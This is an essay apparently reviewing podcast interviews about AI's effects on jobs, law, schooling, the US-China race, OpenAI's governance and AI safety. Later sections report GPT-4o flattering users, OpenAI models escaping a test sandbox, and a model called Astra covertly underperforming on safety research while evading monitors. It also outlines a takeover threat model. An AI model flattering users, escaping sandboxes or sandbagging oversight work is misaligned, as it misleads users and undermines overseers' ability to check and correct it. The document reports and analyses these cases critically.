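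Parrish asked Greg Brockman how much of OpenAI's code AI now writes. "It's hard to know what percent is not," Brockman replied, according to Farnam Street. His answer doesn't tell us how much work is left for people. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, yet about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Engineers can still have plenty to do even when AI writes most of the code.

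Taylor's forecast comes due in April 2027. He looks close to right about what engineers do all day, and he is trying to work that way himself. He told Collison that he wants to stop writing code but finds it "hard, emotionally", because he used to be proud of how elegant his was. He doesn't inspect what a compiler produces, and he sees no good reason to treat an AI's code differently. He suggested that a session with a coding agent should also produce a document explaining what the change was for, since that will outlast the code. He was early about programming languages, because engineers still mostly direct AI to write in languages designed for people. Sumner's project, for example, used Rust, which is more than ten years old.

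### Will there be fewer jobs?

Josh Wolfe made the most specific forecast about programmers. According to Farnam Street's summary of the interview, from early 2025, he thought companies might cut their coding staff by 10 to 30 percent while the remaining developers became 20 to 100 times as productive. He explained this with the Jevons paradox, named after the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal because people found many new uses for cheap steam power. Wolfe expected the same to happen with software, as millions of people who can't program describe what they want in plain English.

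Wolfe's numbers require a large increase in demand for software. If 70 percent of developers remain and each produces 20 times as much, the industry will produce 14 times as much software as before, and at the other extreme of his figures it will produce 90 times as much. Even with that increase, his figures imply fewer programming jobs. Coal miners benefited from better engines because every additional engine still burned coal, but an additional program may need hardly any programmer's work. Extra demand protects jobs only if it grows faster than each worker's output, and the paradox doesn't guarantee that it will.

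Customer service is a useful test because companies already use AI agents there. Taylor told Collison about a retailer whose customers liked its new agent so much that they contacted the company two or three times as often, and its costs barely fell. He also said that the cases left for people are harder and take longer. Together, these effects can keep a company's staffing near its old level even when agents resolve most cases. For example, if an agent resolves 80 percent of cases but the number of cases triples, people handle 60 percent as many as before. If each of those takes 50 percent longer, the company needs 90 percent of its old staff.

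Call center employment has fallen modestly worldwide. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the workforce data firm Revelio Labs found it 5.3 percent below its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, which suggests but doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who left call center jobs found other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. The Philippines is an exception. Its industry association says member firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, as The Straits Times reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (November 2026).

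Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The count could be too high, because chief executives may blame AI for cuts that really came from overhiring, or too low, because it misses companies that quietly stop recruiting instead of laying people off. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of tech.

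That list supports Wolfe's other forecast, that plumbers and maintenance workers are safer than professionals. His reason was that manual work depends on tacit knowledge, like knowing where to tap the pipe, and that robots are still clumsy. "A robot today can't really fully serve a meal," he said. There may be a second reason, at least for now. In the Goldman figures, construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, so AI is creating demand for electricians and builders before any robot competes with them. That demand could end when the building boom does. AI can still affect physical work. Mario Harik, who runs the trucking company XPO, discussed with Parrish how it uses AI and other technology to track performance and cut errors, so workers may keep their jobs but be supervised by software.

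To explain why AI has been slow to affect office work, Taylor told Collison that the unit of AI productivity is "a process, not a person". Taking on a new supplier, for example, involves the legal, finance and IT departments and whoever wanted the supplier. If it takes 17 days, most of that is probably waiting, and giving each employee an AI assistant won't shorten the wait. Someone would have to be in charge of the whole process, and in most companies nobody is. This explanation is persuasive, but it is less reassuring about jobs than Taylor makes it sound, because a company that did reorganize around its processes could need far fewer people in several departments at once.

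Brockman told Kantrowitz that a worker will become the "CEO of a fleet of hundreds of thousands of agents" and set goals without following every detail. He told Parrish much the same, according to Summify's machine-made summary. He acknowledged there would be disruption, advised young people to learn to manage agents, and expected AI to "lift up everyone".

AI agents do need managers, since Epoch AI found that even the best models stop at first attempts and rate their own output above better human work. But the more agents each person can manage, the fewer people a given amount of work requires, so the number of jobs still depends on demand. Brockman also doesn't explain how people would learn to judge work they have never done.

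### Lawyers and their apprentices

The legal profession already faces that problem. Winston Weinberg's company, Harvey, sells AI to law firms. In the opening of The Knowledge Project's *Winston Weinberg*, he described the task as deciding which work a model should do and "where is a human going to actually be reviewing this". The show paraphrases him as arguing that judgment becomes more valuable as routine work gets automated.

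Harvey began with a test in which its founders put 100 real legal questions to GPT-3 and showed the answers to three experienced lawyers. For 86 of the questions, all three said they would send the answer without any edits, according to The Knowledge Project. This was a demanding standard, and the result was remarkable for a model older than ChatGPT.

The test is weaker evidence about legal work in general. The founders ran it themselves and had a company to launch. The result depends heavily on which questions they chose, since a routine question about a tenant's deposit is much easier than one about a disputed merger. The lawyers judged whether they would send each answer, and a confident answer with a mistake can pass that test if they don't look up the law. There was also no comparison with people, and three senior lawyers might well have approved fewer than 86 of 100 answers by a junior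 colleague.

*AI and the Future of Junior Lawyers*, a January 2026 opinion article from the American Inns of Court, was more skeptical. It argued that no AI tool reliably produced work ready to file in court, except for the most routine motions. It cited a federal judge who had to explain to Congress an order full of errors that apparently came from an AI model. Models have improved a good deal since then. But the judge presumably had the judgment Weinberg asks for, and it didn't help because nobody applied it to the order in time.

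Parrish and Weinberg also discussed whether law firms will shrink. Some firms have slowed their hiring of associates or cut the summer programs through which they recruit, according to a 2025 market report cited in Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026). Nik Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Axios that junior lawyers' work has always been for both billing and training. If AI does the work, he said, "there's no real material anymore for them to train on".

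A junior lawyer who reviews thousands of contracts and has a partner correct the mistakes gets the repetition and quick feedback that Parrish described to Tobi Lütke. If Weinberg is right that judgment is becoming more valuable, each firm has reason to want experienced lawyers but to let other firms pay to train them. A shortage of experienced lawyers would take years to appear, because today's partners learned by doing that review work.

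New demand could still make up for the lost work. David Freeman Engstrom of Stanford Law School expects AI to allow new legal business that serves needs nobody meets now. This is plausible because many people can't afford a lawyer, but it requires prices to fall, and so far they haven't. In LawNext's *Harvey Cofounders Answer Tough Questions in Reddit AMA* (2025), Harvey's other founder, Gabriel Pereyra, said clients pay for a complete result and not for the sum of the hours, so making each lawyer faster doesn't automatically make a case cheaper. If he is right, demand for legal work is less likely to grow the way demand for coal did when the engines Jevons described made steam power cheap.

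### Two hours a day at Alpha School

Taylor advised young people to learn how to learn, because anyone whose value lies in mastering today's tools will lose that value when the tools change. He expected AI to help by giving every child a private tutor, which only rich families can afford, and he had used ChatGPT to explain Shakespeare to his daughter.

Joe Liemandt has bet a billion dollars on a stronger version of this idea. At Alpha School, where he is principal, children spend two hours a day on academic lessons delivered by AI and can't move on until they have mastered the material. Adults, called guides, coach and motivate them but don't lecture. Students spend the rest of the day on projects and skills such as leadership. Parrish (2026) introduced the episode by claiming that Alpha's students "consistently score in the top 1% on standardized tests".

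High scores alone can't show that the AI lessons caused them. Alpha is a private school, so its students have parents who sought out an unusual education and could usually pay for it, and many such children would score well anywhere. Parrish did ask who gets in. The phrase "top 1%" is also ambiguous, because a school's average may be in the top 1 percent of schools while its typical student is some way below the top 1 percent of students. The AI is also only one of several unusual things about Alpha. Liemandt talked about paying children to learn, which might raise scores even with ordinary textbooks.

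Another figure from the episode, that children master a year of material in roughly 20 to 22 hours, is hard to take as typical. It presumably refers to one subject. Two hours a day over a 180-day school year comes to 360 hours, enough for about 17 such courses. At that rate, a child taking five subjects would finish twelve grades in about three and a half years. Unless Alpha's students are finishing high school at nine or ten, the figure describes a good case and leaves out the time needed to review and relearn forgotten material.

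A fair test would be simple to design. When a campus had more applicants than places, Alpha could admit children by lottery and later compare the scores of those who won and those who lost. Both groups would have equally ambitious parents, so a lasting gap would be good evidence for the school. To measure how much of the gap came from the AI, Alpha would also have to run some classes with the same guides, projects and payments, but with ordinary teachers instead of the AI for the two hours.

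## Safety, the race between countries and control of AI

Bret Taylor and Josh Wolfe both described AI to Parrish as a contest between countries in which falling behind is dangerous. Farnam Street paraphrases Taylor as saying that Western democracies must lead if AGI is to benefit humanity, while "balancing safety concerns" with competition from abroad. Wolfe compared limits on AI to military rules of engagement. An army with strict rules is at a disadvantage against an enemy with none, and he thought a country that restricted AI could be at a similar disadvantage if its rivals didn't.

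### Racing or slowing down

Two countries developing AI can each carry on or slow down. Carrying on looks better to both, because a country that carries on wins if its rival slows down and avoids falling behind if its rival doesn't. So both carry on, even if each would prefer that neither did.

The conclusion depends on whether the winner could control a superintelligent system. If nobody can, a country gains nothing by building one first and would do better to slow down, as long as its rival did too. Each side would then need a way to check that the other had slowed down, which is hard but is a different problem from winning the race. Wolfe's comparison to rules of engagement doesn't cover this possibility, because a country sets those rules for its own troops. An agreement to slow down would be more like the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which bind both sides.

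Wolfe also argued for deterrence. "If Ukraine had nuclear weapons, Putin wouldn't have invaded," he said, according to Farnam Street. But a country can have a deterrent without being first. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States and still ended up with one. Wolfe's example of a $300,000 drone that could disable an aircraft carrier also suggests that a country with cheaper technology can offset an expensive lead. (The show's summary values the carrier at a trillion dollars. The newest American one cost about $13 billion.)

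His most practical suggestion was an automatic visa for anyone educated in America who commits to working for American companies for five years. He said that 38 percent of AI researchers in the United States come from China. The visa would help the United States compete without anyone having to skip safety tests.

Parrish asked Greg Brockman what would happen if the United States didn't reach AGI first, and they spent 69 seconds on the question in a 73-minute episode, judging by the chapter times in Metacast's *Ai Goes Parabolic* (2026). Brockman said more about who should hold this kind of power when he talked to Ben Thompson of Stratechery five months later. He thought it very important that advanced hacking abilities not stay "locked up forever in a small number of labs", and he expected attackers to get them too. OpenAI calls the time before attackers get them the Defender's Window, when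 companies can use the best models to find and fix their own weaknesses. If he is right, a lead is temporary, and its value depends on how the leader uses it.

Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argued that the idea of a race oversimplifies both countries' goals. Private investment drives AI in the United States, while state planning drives it in China, where policymakers have strong reasons to focus on making their own chips. Nathan Labenz, an AI podcaster, was more worried about what the race might lead to. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, he called backing China into a corner "an extremely risky strategy" that could leave everyone worse off.

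By late 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies were themselves asking for a slower pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. A lab might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

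This plan is compatible with Taylor's wish to stay ahead, at least at first. A country with a lead of several months can wait that long once without falling behind. If it waited with every new model, it could lose its lead unless China slowed down too. After meeting President Xi in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). He gave no details, so this is weak evidence that an agreement is coming, but it counts against the assumption that China would refuse to discuss one.

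David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. People should be suspicious when the largest companies propose the rules for their own industry, but the most burdensome part of this plan, the wait, would fall on those same companies. In *The AI Trilemma*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Sebastian Mallaby describes a wider difficulty for American policymakers, whose goals of staying ahead of China, calming an anxious public and keeping innovation alive partly conflict.

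### The firing of Sam Altman

Even if Western democracies lead, a few private companies will build most of the AI, so it also matters who controls those companies. OpenAI's board tried to use its control on 17 November 2023, when it fired Altman. It said he "was not consistently candid" with the directors but gave no details, as Fortune (2023) reported the next day. The board also removed Brockman as its chairman but said he would stay at the company.

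Brockman heard this on a video call, according to Summify. He felt it was not right, talked briefly with his wife and resigned the same day. The next morning, he and others met at Altman's house and planned a backup company called Phoenix. The support from OpenAI's staff surprised him. So many employees signed a petition for Altman's return that the document crashed. When the board appointed another interim chief executive, more employees prepared to leave.

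Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who had removed Altman, then changed sides. On Monday he wrote on Twitter that he deeply regretted his part in the removal. Farnam Street calls this "the moment Ilya Sutskever's tweet changed everything", and it came at the end of the 72 hours in the episode's title. By the middle of the week, Altman had a deal to return.

Brockman told Stratechery that the crisis came from "interpersonal tensions" that OpenAI had not dealt with early enough, and that technology had little to do with it. He did think the stakes made such tensions harder to bear. Most days at OpenAI are like those at any other company, he said, and people get upset when a colleague leaves them out of a meeting. But as the technology advances, "everyone feels the weight of the world on them".

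Helen Toner, one of the four directors who fired Altman, made a more specific complaint on The TED AI Show in May 2024. She said that he had withheld information from the board for years. According to Toner, the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. (OpenAI has said he had no financial interest in the fund.) The directors kept their plan secret because they expected him to undermine them if he found out, which may explain why Brockman heard so few reasons on the call. In The Economist the same month, Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the four, argued that AI companies can't reliably govern themselves when so much profit is at stake.

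Taylor became chairman as part of the deal that brought Altman back. He and the economist Larry Summers oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. It concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the firing. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, in March 2024, so outsiders can't check the evidence behind it.

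These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Toner's complaint was that the board couldn't supervise a chief executive whose word it couldn't trust. This is a safety problem even if every product on sale that week was safe, because directors can't act on dangers they don't know about. "Interpersonal tensions" may describe how the same events felt to Brockman, but the phrase leaves out the board's responsibility to supervise the chief executive.

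The crisis also showed that the board's legal power meant little without support inside the company. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Many also had money at stake because OpenAI was planning a sale of employees' shares. Any future board, including Taylor's, that wants to remove a popular chief executive has to expect the same response.

### Flattery

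Parrish also asked Brockman whether chatbots just tell people what they want to hear. A year earlier, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). It had trained the model with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

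Any company that trains models on people's approval can run into this problem, because people often approve of answers that please them. It is especially bad when people use a model to help with decisions, as Parrish recommends, because someone who has half decided may mistake the model's agreement for a second opinion. Inversion, one of Farnam Street's mental models, should help. A user can ask what would make a plan fail, or present it as a rival's plan, so that criticism is the pleasing answer.

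Altman worries about this on a larger scale. According to the show notes for his October 2025 interview with Tyler Cowen, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler), accidental persuasion by AI worries him more than an intentional takeover. ChatGPT has about a billion users, so even a slight tendency in its answers could move public opinion without anyone planning it.

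### Hidden reasoning

Parrish also asked why ChatGPT no longer shows its reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes while working towards an answer. According to Summify's summary, the reason is commercial. Competitors can copy a model by training their own on its outputs, a practice called distillation (the summary mistakenly uses the word for OpenAI's defense against it). The copy learns much more from a worked solution than from an answer alone.

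In September 2026, three US security agencies made the same complaint publicly, accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). How much the companies gained is less clear. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an American official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

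OpenAI had given more reasons than this when it released o1, its first reasoning model, which showed users only a summary of its reasoning. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (September 2024) lists competitive advantage, user experience and the possibility of monitoring the model for safety among the factors OpenAI had considered.

OpenAI argued that hiding raw traces from the public would help with safety monitoring. Its reasoning was that a raw trace can reveal that a model is planning to manipulate its user, but only if training hasn't taught the model to make its traces look acceptable. If the public could read the traces, OpenAI argued, it would be under pressure to train the model to keep them polite and within company policy, and they would then reveal less.

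This is a good argument for not showing raw traces to the public. It doesn't apply to outside inspectors, who could read them in confidence, as the evaluators in Amodei's plan might. Until inspectors can read them, everyone else depends on OpenAI to report what the traces contain. The traces may also become less useful to OpenAI, because frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, as the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

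### Who gets the compute

Brockman told Kantrowitz that there will never be enough compute to meet demand. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had already committed about $1.4 trillion to build 30 gigawatts of capacity when it was earning about $13 billion a year. Given the shortage, Parrish asked how OpenAI would decide whose queries to serve.

According to Summify, Brockman wants to keep a free version of ChatGPT for everyone and also give very large amounts of compute to hard problems, perhaps with a whole data center working on cancer. These goals compete for the same chips. OpenAI already has to make such choices. Brockman told Stratechery that it cancelled Sora, its video generator, because entertainment had become a lower priority. He called health core to OpenAI's mission and said that about 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health.

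Most people would probably agree with putting health ahead of video clips. Later choices will be harder, such as whether to give compute to a drug company that can pay or a poor country's health ministry that can't. A free version doesn't solve this, because a company that runs a thousand agents for a week can do far more than someone who gets a quick answer from a small model, even though both have "access to AI". A promise of broad access means little unless it specifies how much compute people will get, and at present OpenAI decides that.

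### Regulation and learning by release

According to Summify's summary, Brockman discussed regulation by comparing AI with electricity and cars, which people learned to live with by developing safety standards, infrastructure and education. He also wanted rules on privacy, a fair distribution of AI's economic benefits and "privilege", which presumably means protecting conversations with an AI as the law protects those with a lawyer.

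He favors what OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The company releases intermediate versions, sees what goes wrong and fixes it before releasing something stronger. With GPT-3, it discovered that people were using the model to write medical spam, which it hadn't expected. OpenAI has also delayed a release when it saw a reason to. It finished training GPT-4 around August 2022 but didn't release it until the following March.

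Iterative deployment works for harms that people notice and can repair. Cars are a less comforting example than Brockman suggests, because they had been killing people for decades before governments required seat belts. Society could learn slowly because no single crash threatened everyone. Iterative deployment also does nothing about accidents before a model's release.

OpenAI admitted that two of its models had escaped from their testing environment, Mallaby said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. Thompson asked Brockman about an incident in which OpenAI's AI got out of its sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated, and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. Thompson asked why OpenAI had not used its own models to test whether the sandbox was secure.

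Brockman replied that there had been a sandbox and that the AI had done "very creative things" to get out. He said that some of OpenAI's best engineers had built a much more secure sandbox early in the year, but he didn't say whether the escaped AI had been inside it. Since the escape, OpenAI has moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work and used Astra to look for holes in its own systems. These measures are serious, but they came after the accident, and OpenAI had been expecting models with strong hacking skills since at least February.

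### Losing control

By September 2026 Brockman was talking about safety more urgently. He told Thompson that safety, security and alignment (getting an AI to do what people intend) were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development". He also said people must keep control of AI forever. His April episode with Parrish has 34 chapters, including one about regulation and one about flattery, but none has a title about people losing control of AI. Some of the difference is due to the interviewers, since Thompson had an accident to ask about.

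Brockman gave an example of control in practice from the design of OpenAI's own chip. With a month left before a deadline, an AI model had found some improvements to the design. The engineers could spend the month reading its changes or let it look for more. They chose to let it continue and read the changes afterwards. Brockman thought this was acceptable because automated checks could confirm that the design was still correct. He said people can leave AI's work unread if they have strong enough guardrails, as long as they remain accountable for the result. That seems sensible for chip design, but few jobs have checks that good.

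Brockman also said that many of the instructions OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written for earlier models made Astra perform worse. Thompson asked whether giving AIs fewer and fewer rules would eventually make them uncontrollable. Brockman agreed that this was "the core of this moment" and proposed raising the standards for safety and alignment along with capability, and keeping models monitorable.

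He called Astra OpenAI's "most aligned model yet". Two months later, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16 percent when it was framed as making AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior. Astra may still be better aligned on average, but its poor work on safety research is a worrying exception because the labs want to use AI to help make later models safe.

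Parrish himself raised the larger danger with Tobi Lütke, but none of his main AI guests were safety specialists, so the case for taking it seriously is easier to find on other podcasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, made that case in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025.

The argument starts from the fact that developers train a model by rewarding what it does, and can't write its goals in directly or reliably read them afterwards. A model that behaves well might share its developers' goals, or it might have learned that good behavior gets rewarded. These look alike in tests, and the difference would only show once the model could achieve its goals without people's approval. Meanwhile, companies and armies have reasons to hand over more decisions to AI, since they will otherwise lose to rivals that do. Eventually, a few superintelligent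 systems with values nobody chose could control the weapons and the information people see.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, doubts that better training would solve this. He argued on Clearer Thinking that a true superintelligence would be too fast and complex for people to control, and compared the idea to "a fern controlling General Motors".

For such a catastrophe to happen, the models have to develop lasting goals of their own, the monitoring has to fail, and progress has to be too fast for people to react. Taylor's and Wolfe's points about slow clinical trials and clumsy robots are reasons to expect more time. There will also be systems between today's models and Aguirre's General Motors, and people may be able to use the ones they trust to watch the stronger ones. Brockman's step-by-step approach depends on this.

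The accidents of 2026 support both sides to some extent. Models escaped from tests and hid poor work, as people who worry about control had predicted, but OpenAI discovered this and published its findings. Those models were still fairly easy to catch, so catching them is limited evidence about stronger ones, especially as the monitors had missed most of Astra's poor work. Kokotajlo would rather governments delayed superintelligence, and *AI 2040: Plan A*, which he co-wrote and discussed on Lawfare's podcast, proposes a way to do so. Countries that think like Wolfe would have to be persuaded, and for them a delay is only worth accepting if they can check that their rivals have slowed down too.
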